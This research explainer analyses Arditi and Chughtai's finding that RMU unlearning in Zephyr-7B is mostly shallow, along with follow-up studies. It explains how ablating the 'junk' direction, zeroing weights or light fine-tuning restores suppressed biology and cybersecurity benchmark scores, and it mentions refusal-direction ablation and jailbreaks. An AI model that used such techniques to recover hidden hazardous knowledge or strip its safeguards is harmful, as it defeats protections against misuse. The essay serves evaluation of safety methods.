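# Arditi and Chughtai's finding that RMU unlearning is mostly shallow

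## How RMU is meant to make a model forget

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) retrains a language model to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined the internals of one RMU model in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (July 2024) and found that the method works largely by adding a large fixed vector to the model's internal state on hazardous prompts. Removing that vector restored about 71% of the score the model had lost on a biology test and about 45% of the score it had lost on a cybersecurity test.

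*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Readers need a rough picture of the mechanism to see what RMU does to a model and why a single vector could matter so much.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B, the open seven-billion-parameter model whose RMU version Arditi and Chughtai studied, has 32 layers.

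Their analysis relies on a description of those layers from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher who knows which vector a layer has added can subtract it.

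Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. RMU targets the activations in the residual stream at a given depth. For each token, these form a vector whose norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

RMU trains only the MLP block, which has two tables of weights. The input weights hold one pattern per neuron, and the block measures how well the token's vector matches each pattern. There are typically four times as many neurons as numbers in the residual stream's vector. The output weights hold one vector per neuron. A neuron with a strong match adds a large multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, while one with a poor match adds little or nothing. Leaving out constant terms, the block adds φ(x·W_in)·W_out, where x is the token's vector and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately.

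*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that this arrangement works as a memory, in which the input pattern picks out a certain kind of text and the output vector favours the tokens that tend to follow it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the block, which seems about the right level of confidence. The developers of RMU worked from this idea and trained only the MLP blocks, on the assumption that those blocks encode the model's knowledge.

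### WMDP and the trouble with refusal

Li, Pan and colleagues published RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with a test for it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. In the paper's conference version, it has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

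The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and removed any that reviewers judged sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on that set was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on more dangerous ones, at least in multiple-choice form. It is weaker evidence about real misuse, because a model can do well by having memorised the open-access papers behind many of the questions, and a right answer does not show that the model could help anyone carry out a plan. Li and colleagues also note that a model may have more knowledge than its answers reveal, which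 is the possibility that matters most for RMU.

Refusal training, an existing safeguard, teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. But the model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (an input built to get round the refusal) can bring it out. The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, says that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, while unlearning methods remove it "from the model altogether". If that were so, a jailbreak would have no hazardous knowledge to bring out. Li and colleagues therefore wanted unlearning in addition to refusal, chiefly for companies that keep their weights private and could apply it just before deploying a model.

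### The two losses

RMU is a kind of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, and it uses two sets of text. The forget set represents the knowledge the model should lose. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers that the WMDP questions came from, and for cybersecurity they used GitHub passages that another language model had rated as highly relevant. They kept the questions themselves out of the training data because they aimed to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of text. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and for this they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

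Training goes like this:

1. Draw a random vector u, with every entry uniform on [0, 1), and divide it by its length so that it becomes a unit vector. Multiply it by a constant c. The target c·u then stays fixed for the whole run.
2. Put a passage from the forget set through the model and take its activations a' at one chosen layer. The forget loss is their squared distance from the target, ||a' − c·u||².
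3. Put a passage from the retain set through the model and through a frozen copy of the original. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations at the same layer, ||a' − a||².
4. Add the two as L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where α says how much the retain loss counts. Adjust the weights slightly to lower L, and repeat for a few hundred batches.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues measured both losses at layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1200. They let training change only layers 5, 6 and 7, which they found sufficient and which saves a lot of memory. Within those layers it touches only the MLP blocks, and Arditi and Chughtai point out that the code changes only the output weights. The neurons in question go on responding to the same patterns as before, and RMU alters what they add to the stream. (Arditi and Chughtai write "layer 8" for the place where the losses apply,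 because the output of layer 7 is the input to layer 8.)

Neither loss includes facts or right or wrong answers. The forget loss is zero once hazardous text produces the vector c·u at layer 7, regardless of what else the weights store. Training changes the input to the roughly two dozen later layers but not their weights, so any hazardous facts stored in those weights are still there.

Shkabrii and colleagues split the forget loss into two parts. For a batch of activations z with mean z̄, the average of ||z − c·u||² equals ||z̄ − c·u||² plus the average of ||z − z̄||². Lowering the first part moves the batch as a whole towards the target c·u, and lowering the second reduces the differences between tokens. If every token's activation reached c·u exactly, the later layers would receive the same vector for every passage and could not tell passages apart. In practice the activations only come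 close. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, modelled the result as c·u plus a little noise and argued that the model's next-token predictions should then become more random and less confident. On WMDP questions, they found that the RMU version of Zephyr-7B generally gave its highest-scoring next token a lower score than the original model did.

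The size of c matters. Dang and colleagues kept it at 6.5 and applied the losses at different layers. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10, where activations on hazardous text start out shorter than 6.5 and grow towards it during training. From layer 11 on, the activations were already longer than the target. Their norms did not change, the forget loss did not converge, and the unlearning was poor. At layers where RMU works, a larger c lowers WMDP scores further but also reduces general ability more. So RMU seems to need a target longer than the usual activations at the layer where it is applied.

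### What happened to the scores

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.2% and on WMDP-Cyber from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a little over four fifths of its margin above chance on both tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The chemistry score did not change. Older methods did much worse on the same model. Li and colleagues tried three, and the one that lowered biology accuracy the most brought it to 43.8% and lost almost seven points on MMLU. RMU gave similar results on two larger models. Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and from 49.7% to 29.0% on cybersecurity, and Mixtral-8x7B fell from 74.8% to 34.0% and from 52.0% to 30.8%. Neither lost more than two points on MMLU.

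Zephyr-7B's scores fell much more in some MMLU subjects than its average shows. Its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Nobody had meant to remove knowledge of these introductory subjects. Its scores fell by only about five points in college biology and one point in college computer science.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the retain set, since nothing in Wikitext separates ordinary virology from the hazardous kind. They had collected retain texts on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because closely related text tended to reteach the model the forgotten material. The pattern of losses is also consistent with training having taught the early layers to react to a whole subject area, without distinguishing the dangerous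 facts within it.

### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), was meant to give the model the knowledge of a beginner. They ran the original model on a prompt describing it as a novice in some hazardous subject and on another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The difference, h, was supposed to represent the absence of knowledge. The forget loss then pulled the activations on hazardous text towards a + c·h, where a is the original activations and c scales the push in the "novice-like" direction.

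On the question set of the first release, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. When Li and colleagues tested which parts of CUT mattered, they found that the effect came from the growth in the norm of the activations, not from the novice direction. They replaced the novice vectors with random ones of the same length, the method still performed well, and this simplified version became RMU. On Yi-34B, they saw the norms on hazardous text rise sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing text stayed roughly the same.

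*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) later replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The drop in WMDP scores therefore does not depend on a direction that represents ignorance, though the choice of direction can affect behaviour.

There is little reason to describe RMU as turning an expert into a novice. A novice gives wrong or vague answers in good English, but the RMU version of Yi-34B produced gibberish when Li and colleagues attacked it with an automated jailbreak. They did have some evidence that the change went deeper than the output, since linear probes (simple classifiers that look for the right answer in the activations) did only slightly better than chance. But further training on the cybersecurity forget set brought the WMDP-Cyber score back,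 and they wrote that RMU "is unable to prevent finetuning from recovering performance". This casts doubt on the launch post's claim of removal but does not refute it, since the forget set covers the same material and the model may have learned some of it afresh. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the lost score depended on the large vector itself, and Arditi and Chughtai took up that question.

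## What Arditi and Chughtai did and found

Arditi and Chughtai's post is an informal research note based on a few days' work during the summer 2024 round of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Arditi ran all the experiments and wrote the text, and Chughtai suggested experiments and gave feedback. They studied two models, the original Zephyr-7B-beta and the RMU version that Li and colleagues released.

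### Where the two models part ways

The RMU model writes gibberish in response to hazardous prompts. One test prompt is about how Thumb mode, a compact instruction format on ARM processors, affects exploit development. The original model starts a sensible answer about a 16-bit instruction set, but the RMU model starts with "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after" and continues with stray words and line breaks.

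The breakdown can also be gradual. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked the same RMU model a harmless question about protecting oneself from bacteria. The model began with ordinary advice on washing hands, then misspelled a word, drifted into meaningless sentences and ended up repeating fragments. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious word disrupts the model, causing it to write more such words.

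To find where the two models' activations diverge, Arditi and Chughtai ran a few hazardous prompts through both models and compared the norm and cosine similarity of the activations at each prompt's last token. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 8, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations fell sharply and the norm of the RMU model's activations jumped.

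The jump in norm occurs where we would expect, since RMU's losses apply at the start of layer 8. It suggests that the model simply learned to add a large vector to the residual stream just before layer 8 when a prompt is hazardous, and to add nothing otherwise. Arditi and Chughtai call this vector "junk".

Researchers often call it "noise" too, which can mislead because RMU's target is random but fixed. If the model added fresh noise at each token, there would be no single direction to remove. Łucki and colleagues have some direct evidence that the vector is fixed, from a biology question. After layer 7 of the RMU model, the activations from the first hazardous word onwards mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another, and they looked very different from the activations before that word. The original model showed no such pattern. These results are consistent with a keyword switching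 on a fixed vector that then stays on, though they come from only one prompt.

### Estimating the junk direction

Arditi and Chughtai next estimated the direction of the added vector using difference in means, a method that had worked well on a related problem a month earlier. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. In 13 open chat models, removing the resulting direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

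For RMU, the comparison is between two models on the same prompts. If m_RMU and m_orig are the average last-token activations of the RMU model and the original on a set of hazardous prompts, the estimated junk direction is

û = (m_RMU − m_orig) / ||m_RMU − m_orig||.

This comparison is arguably cleaner than the one in the refusal work. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a difference in means includes both. Here the prompts are identical, so the subject matter cancels and only the average effect of RMU training remains.

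The choice of the last token may be a weakness. Łucki and colleagues found that a few chat-format tokens near the end of their prompt, which carried no content, were less similar to the other affected tokens. If a prompt ends with such tokens, its last position may not be typical of the rest. The estimate still had a large effect, but a better one might have had a larger effect.

Arditi and Chughtai separately estimated two junk directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both in every intervention. A quick calculation shows that removing only one would not have been enough. Every entry of an RMU target is positive, so two targets drawn separately point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.75. Removing the biology target's direction would shorten the cybersecurity vector but leave about two thirds of its length.

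### Removing it

Directional ablation means deleting whatever part of an activation lies along a chosen direction. For an activation h and a unit vector û, the new activation is

h' = h − (h·û)û.

The dot product h·û measures how far h extends along û, and the formula subtracts that much of û from h. Arditi and Chughtai applied the formula to every intermediate activation in the residual stream, so the RMU model could no longer use the junk direction at any depth.

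To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the original model's activation is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and RMU adds 12 along the third axis.

- The RMU activation is (2, 2, 13), with length 13.3. Its cosine similarity with the original is 21 / (3 × 13.3), or about 0.53.
- Ablating the third axis gives (2, 2, 0), with length 2.8. The cosine similarity is now 8 / (3 × 2.83), or about 0.94.

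So a large added vector can make two activations look very different even when most of their content is the same. The similarity does not return to 1 because ablation removed the original activation's own component of 1 along the third axis together with the added 12.

In a real model this side effect is probably smaller, though not guaranteed to be, because the vectors have thousands of entries and a single direction usually accounts for only a small part of each vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation sets the component along a direction to zero whether or not zero is a normal value for it, and reports one model whose output became nonsense as a result.

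Zephyr, by contrast, became coherent again. With both directions ablated, the RMU model answered the Thumb-mode question by describing a compressed instruction encoding for ARM microcontrollers, which is close to the original model's answer. Most of the cosine similarity with the original returned, and the norms looked much like the original's.

The ablated model's answers still differed from the original model's. When one biology prompt asked for a mutation with a particular effect, the original model named one, but the ablated model replied in fluent English that no such mutation was known. Examples like this left open the possibility that the junk vector caused the gibberish and that RMU had removed the knowledge separately. Arditi and Chughtai therefore tested the ablated model on WMDP.

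### Why ablation could have failed

The forget loss reaches zero only when the activation on hazardous text *equals* c·u, which is a more drastic change than adding a vector. If RMU had achieved this, removing the direction of u would have left a vector of zeros for every token of every hazardous passage. The later layers would have received no information about the passage, and the WMDP score would have stayed near chance.

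If training only adds a multiple of û to the original activation a, the model computes a + kû, and ablation leaves a without its small component along û. The later layers then receive almost the same input as in the original model, and because RMU never changed their weights, they can process it as usual. A large recovery in the score is therefore evidence that RMU mostly added a vector and left the other content in place.

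Training might settle for that because adding one vector may be an easy way to remove most of the forget loss. In the three-number example, let the target be (0, 0, 13). The original activation (2, 2, 1) has a forget loss of 4 + 4 + 144 = 152. Adding 12 along the third axis cuts the loss to 8 without changing the first two numbers. The real proportions will be different. The remaining loss comes from the content that distinguishes one passage from another. Wiping that content would lower the forget loss further, but the weights involved also serve harmless text, where the retain loss penalizes the change.

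The recovery does not fit Dang and colleagues' assumption that everything apart from c·u is small random error. If that were so, ablation would have left only randomness, and the trained model could not have answered more questions than before. The trained model also stops well short of the collapse to a single point that Shkabrii and colleagues derive from the forget loss. Even at the cosine similarity of 0.8 that Łucki and colleagues measured, tokens are 37 degrees apart, which is enough for them to differ considerably in content.

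The result also helps explain why the linear probes of Li and colleagues did little better than chance. A probe detects only what is in the model's activations, and facts stored in the weights don't appear there unless the model uses them. Łucki and colleagues could decode correct answers from the original Zephyr at layer 19, well after the layer where RMU adds its vector. In the RMU model, the layers that normally compute the answer receive a badly distorted input, so the probes may have failed because the model never computed the answer.

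### How much of the score came back

Arditi and Chughtai report the result as the share of the lost score that ablation restores:

gap recovered = (ablated score − RMU score) / (original score − RMU score).

A value of 0 means that ablation had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the performance the model had lost to unlearning. Arditi and Chughtai found values of about 0.71 on WMDP-Bio and about 0.45 on WMDP-Cyber.

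With Li and colleagues' scores for the two models, these shares translate into approximate accuracies of 31.2 + 0.71 × (63.7 − 31.2), or about 54%, for biology and 28.2 + 0.45 × (44.0 − 28.2), or about 35%, for cybersecurity. The inputs are rounded, but the biology estimate agrees well with the 54.2% that Łucki and colleagues report for the same ablation.

Ablation recovered much more of the loss in biology than in cybersecurity, where more than half remained, so the word "mostly" in the post's title fits only biology. Across both tests combined, RMU reduced the number of correct answers by roughly 730 and ablation restored about 435, or 60%, so the title is defensible as an overall summary.

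Some of that difference could be chance. The cybersecurity gap is about 16 points, half the size of the biology gap, and Łucki and colleagues warn that this makes results on it more volatile. With 1,987 questions, the standard error of a single cybersecurity score is about one point, or 7% of the gap. The 45% is therefore fairly imprecise, but chance seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 45% and 71%.

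Ablation could hardly have added knowledge to the model. Arditi and colleagues show that the same intervention is equivalent to a fixed edit of the weights that stops the model from writing along the chosen direction. The edit contains no facts about biology, and two directions could not hold the answers to hundreds of questions. Any knowledge the ablated model shows must already have been in the RMU model's weights. So 71% and 45% look more like lower limits on the hidden knowledge than estimates of it, at least for knowledge that a multiple-choice test can detect.

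WMDP scoring takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most likely, so a model can score well by recognising an answer it could not have produced or explained. A higher score therefore need not mean that the ablated model has regained everything the original could do in free text, as its reply about the mutation illustrates.

The post lacks two checks. Arditi and Chughtai report no control in which they ablate random directions, which would show whether the recovery depends on the junk directions in particular. Random directions would be unlikely to restore coherence, norms and similarity to the original all at once, and in a 2026 replication on another model, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found no significant recovery from ablating them. The post also lacks the reverse experiment, in which the junk vectors are added to the original Zephyr to measure how much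 of the score loss they cause by themselves. Arditi and colleagues had run both kinds of experiment on the refusal direction, and adding it on harmless prompts made the models refuse those too.

It is also unclear how far the percentages carry over to other RMU models. Li and colleagues set the target length c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but to 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, and on Yi-34B they applied the losses at layer 15. The values of c are hard to compare because activations differ in size between models, but the balance between hiding knowledge and damaging it could easily be different with those settings.

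### What might explain the rest

Arditi and Chughtai call the part of the performance loss that ablation undoes "shallow" unlearning and the part that remains "deep" unlearning. They hypothesize that deep unlearning occurs because training, which changes only the neurons' output weights, turns the output vectors of neurons that respond to hazardous text towards the junk direction. Presumably the original output of these neurons helped the model answer questions on the subject. Ablation removes the junk direction from the new output but cannot restore the part of the original output that training destroyed.

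This hypothesis requires the neurons to lose some of their old output as well as gain the junk. If training changes a neuron's output vector from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 12), ablating the third axis restores it perfectly. If training changes it to (1, 0, 12) instead, ablation leaves (1, 0, 0), and two thirds of the neuron's old contribution is gone. The hypothesis is plausible because, once the junk vector is in place, training can reduce the remaining forget loss only by shrinking the old output. Arditi and Chughtai ran preliminary experiments to check it more directly, but the results were inconclusive.

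Even if they are right, "deep" is a strong word for the damage. RMU doesn't change the later layers' weights, so any facts stored there would remain, but the model could no longer produce the input needed to retrieve them.

The intervention itself could also account for some of the remaining gap. Ablation deletes the original model's own component along each junk direction, which may have been useful. Arditi and Chughtai could have measured this effect by ablating the same directions in the original model and seeing how far its score fell, but they report no such test. Some of the junk would also have survived if their estimate of the directions was slightly off, or if the direction of the added vector varies slightly between layers. Each of these possibilities would make the deep part of the unlearning look larger than it is. Łucki and colleagues tested the last possibility by estimating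 a separate direction for each layer.

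## Was the remaining knowledge erased?

Ablation did not restore about 29% of the lost biology score and 55% of the lost cybersecurity score. Arditi and Chughtai called this remainder deep unlearning. RMU may have erased the remaining knowledge, or the ablation may have been too crude to uncover it. One way to find out is to improve the ablation and see whether the remainder shrinks.

### One direction per layer

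Łucki and colleagues did this later in 2024, on the same released Zephyr model. They ran the original and RMU models on questions that another language model had written from the forget texts, and computed the difference between the two models' average activations at the output of each layer. This gave them a direction for each layer, which they removed at that layer, whereas Arditi and Chughtai had used a single direction for each subject across all layers.

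| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| RMU model | 29.9% | 27.7% |
| RMU model, the post's ablation | 54.2% | not reported |
| RMU model, one direction per layer | 64.7% | 41.6% |

The ablation closed the whole gap on biology. On cybersecurity, it closed about 93% of the gap, compared with 45% in the post. Each score has a standard error of roughly one point, so neither is clearly different from the original model's. The pattern held when the researchers put the questions in Zephyr's chat format (63.0% against 63.5% on biology, 41.9% against 41.8% on cybersecurity). The MMLU score rose only from 57.1% to 57.3%, so the ablation had not simply made the model better at tests.

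This is strong evidence that most of the "deep" part was hidden too. Like the post's ablation, this one could hardly have supplied the answers, because each layer's direction is the same for every question. Under the neuron hypothesis, training destroyed part of what some neurons contributed, which would cause a loss that no ablation could undo. No such loss remains on biology, and only about one point remains on cybersecurity. Some neurons may still have lost part of their output, but if so, this barely lowered the model's score on this benchmark.

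The post's ablation fell ten points short on biology. Łucki and colleagues found that ablating at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU had trained, was enough to recover everything, while ablating at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. A plausible explanation for the shortfall is that each trained layer adds a somewhat different vector. The forget loss applies only to the total at the output of layer 7, so the three contributions need not point in the same direction. A single direction could fit the total well and still miss part of what layer 5 adds, which layers 6 and 7 then receive as input. But the two studies also used different prompts to estimate their directions, so the number of directions may not explain all of the improvement.

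In another version of the experiment, Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions without the original model, by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions with its own activations on harmless text. The model then scored 52.5% or 54.6% on biology, depending on the harmless text, and lost a few points on MMLU. Measured by the share of the gap recovered, unlearning in the same weights therefore looks anywhere from about 65% to 100% shallow, so the apparent size of the deep part depends largely on how well the researcher estimates the directions.

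Łucki and colleagues zeroed the weights that mattered on the forget set but not on MMLU, which made up 0.9% of the RMU model's weights. Biology accuracy rose to 54.0% and cybersecurity accuracy to 41.8%. Zeroing weights is about as unlikely as ablation to add facts to a model, so this result also suggests that the recovered knowledge had not been erased.

### A reaction to words

Token-level results from the same paper help explain how a model can hold knowledge without using it. In the biology question that Łucki and colleagues examined, a fragment of the word "virulence" set off the distortion, which then persisted through the tokens that followed. They compare this to a step function, which is flat until some threshold and then jumps. The affected tokens are very similar to one another at layer 7, but their similarity falls to around 0.3 as later layers transform the distorted input.

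The trigger does not depend on what the user wants to know. The harmless question about protecting oneself from bacteria set it off, as did versions with "viruses" or "pathogens" in place of "bacteria". RMU had presumably not erased the advice to wash one's hands, since the model gave it correctly before breaking down. An RMU model can therefore fail to express knowledge it clearly retains, so its failure on a hazardous question is poor evidence that RMU erased the answer.

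### Why linear probes cannot settle the matter

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. They took the near-chance results as a sign that RMU did more than mask knowledge. If the knowledge were only masked at the output, one might expect a probe to find the answer in some layer.

But a probe reads activations rather than weights, so it can't detect an answer that the distorted input kept the model from computing. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this point about probes in general and gives RMU as an example.

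Łucki and colleagues came close to showing directly that a model's weights can support nearly all of its original performance even when its activations give a near-chance reading. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to read off an answer. The best layer scored 66.2% on biology for the original Zephyr and 31.8% for the RMU model. Yet the same RMU weights scored 64.7% once the researchers removed the added vectors. Li and colleagues themselves allowed that a method that trains only three layers perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

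The distorted activations may also hold more knowledge than the linear probes suggested. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes that answer in words instead of choosing among four options. They started each layer's probe from a copy of the model's output step and trained it on 80% of the WMDP-Bio questions, rewritten without the answer choices. A language model then graded the probes' answers to the remaining 20%. The probes recovered more from the RMU model than the linear results had led people to expect. RMU was also more vulnerable to this test than two other methods, although it had lowered the multiple-choice score more than they had.

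If RMU had collapsed every hazardous passage to the same point, as Shkabrii and colleagues describe, no probe could have distinguished one question from another. This result therefore fits with the recovery under ablation, which also implies that much of the original content survives alongside the added vector. But a probe with this much capacity can learn biology from its training questions, and some of its output may come from them. Running the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge would help show how much. Until someone does that, the result is only suggestive, and the ablation is better evidence against the linear probes.

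### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger offer a clear definition of removal, which makes these results easier to judge. If unlearning removes a fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been had the model trained on a different answer. For example, a model might train on either 1948 or 1949 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, which cannot be guessed. After unlearning, even someone with unlimited skill should be unable to learn anything about the year from the weights.

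In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is much stricter than a low test score. It is also stricter than the post's notion of deep unlearning, since knowledge can survive one kind of ablation and still leave traces in the weights. The restriction to answers that cannot be guessed matters, because a model can often work out a forgotten fact from others that it is supposed to keep.

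Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some does not help with the rest.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the facts are independent, retraining on some of them cannot teach the model the held-out ones. But it may undo whatever was stopping the model from expressing them, since the same unlearning process acted on both groups. A high score on the held-out facts then means they were still in the weights.

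Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested RMU and two other methods. Their data included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, which left 785 of the original 3,260. Each test set had 157 questions and each retraining set 628. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They set the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%.

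Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge that the model had acquired in its original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. The measure gives higher figures than the gap recovered, which the post uses. For example, if the original model scores 60% and retraining raises the unlearned model from 30% to 53%, the recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%, but the gap recovered is 23/30, or 77%. In this example, a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 42%. The 88% therefore isn't directly comparable with the post's 71%, though it does make large-scale erasure unlikely.

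Deeb and Roger repeated the test on the Zephyr RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and most of the lost accuracy came back there too. They also increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%. Accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining, so RMU had damaged the model's general performance without removing the dates.

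In one experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the two other methods, which suggests that those methods had removed much of the information, or at least hidden it from this test. The test is much better at refuting a claim of removal than at confirming one, because a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then not expose the others.

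### The same ablation on other models

Most of this evidence about ablation comes from a single Zephyr model, but the 2026 replication repeated the post's experiment on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 28.0% after RMU. Ablation raised the score to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the loss, while MMLU scores stayed flat. Ablating random directions or a matched control direction produced no significant recovery. These results make it less likely that the original finding was specific to one model.

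The replication also covered five other unlearned versions of the model:

| Method | Gap recovered | WMDP-Bio before ablation | WMDP-Bio after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

The last two methods, GradDiff and NPO-ILU, showed no confirmed recovery. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Its 64% is probably the least meaningful result in the table, though it looks like the best, because the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. The model could apparently favour the right letter more often without being able to say anything sensible about the question.

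duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, a write-up of an undergraduate thesis, reports a similar experiment on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The junk directions for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, so duahaulaplanh averaged them and ablated the result. This recovered 74.2% of the gap on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity, and a random direction recovered almost nothing. The thesis treats the remaining quarter to a third as a genuine and diffuse change to the weights. That seems too quick. The figure comes from subtracting what one ablation recovered from the total loss, exactly as in the post, and on Zephyr a remainder of that size disappeared when Łucki and colleagues ablated a direction for each layer.

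### Recovered scores and recovered knowledge

A model can choose the correct letter without sound reasoning, so the replication examined what the RMU version of Llama wrote on a small sample of questions where ablation had changed its answer. Its reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases. In 23%, it chose the correct letter but the text gave no support for it, and in 37%, the text was incoherent or contradicted the choice.

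Guessing would produce some of this. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. At 53.9% accuracy, k is about 39%, and nearly three in ten correct answers are lucky guesses. About 70% of the correct answers should then have sound reasoning behind them, so 40% is still low. Part of the shortfall seems to come from a general impairment of the model. On questions it answered correctly both before and after ablation, 37% of its explanations were also contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Ablation had restored only part of the score, and writing a coherent explanation is harder than ranking four letters.

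Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raise two more general objections to this kind of evidence. One is that a test may teach the model what the test is meant to uncover. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions existed, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known, so it must have picked up some regularity in how the questions were written.

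This objection is serious for tests that involve training, but it does not apply to ablation, which involves none. It applies most strongly to Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes. It also applies to Deeb and Roger's retraining test, and their choice of denominator does not address it, since retraining could teach both models the same tricks. They do have a good check for the birthdays dataset. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, not far above chance. RMU's recovery rate was also high on that dataset, so the conclusion about RMU does not depend on the messier datasets.

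Feng and colleagues also discuss Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning results, but they mistakenly attribute a recovery to 62.4% on biology to five samples from the retain set. Those samples came from the forget set. The retain-set result was 61.6%, after training on ten samples. That is still a gain of around 400 correct answers, far more than ten passages of other biology could plausibly have taught. The replication gives cleaner evidence, because its author fine-tuned the RMU version of Llama on school-level arithmetic problems, which contain no virology. The model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, closing about 92% of the gap, while MMLU fell by three points. So on this model too, most of the knowledge that the single-direction ablation had not recovered seems to have been hidden rather than erased.

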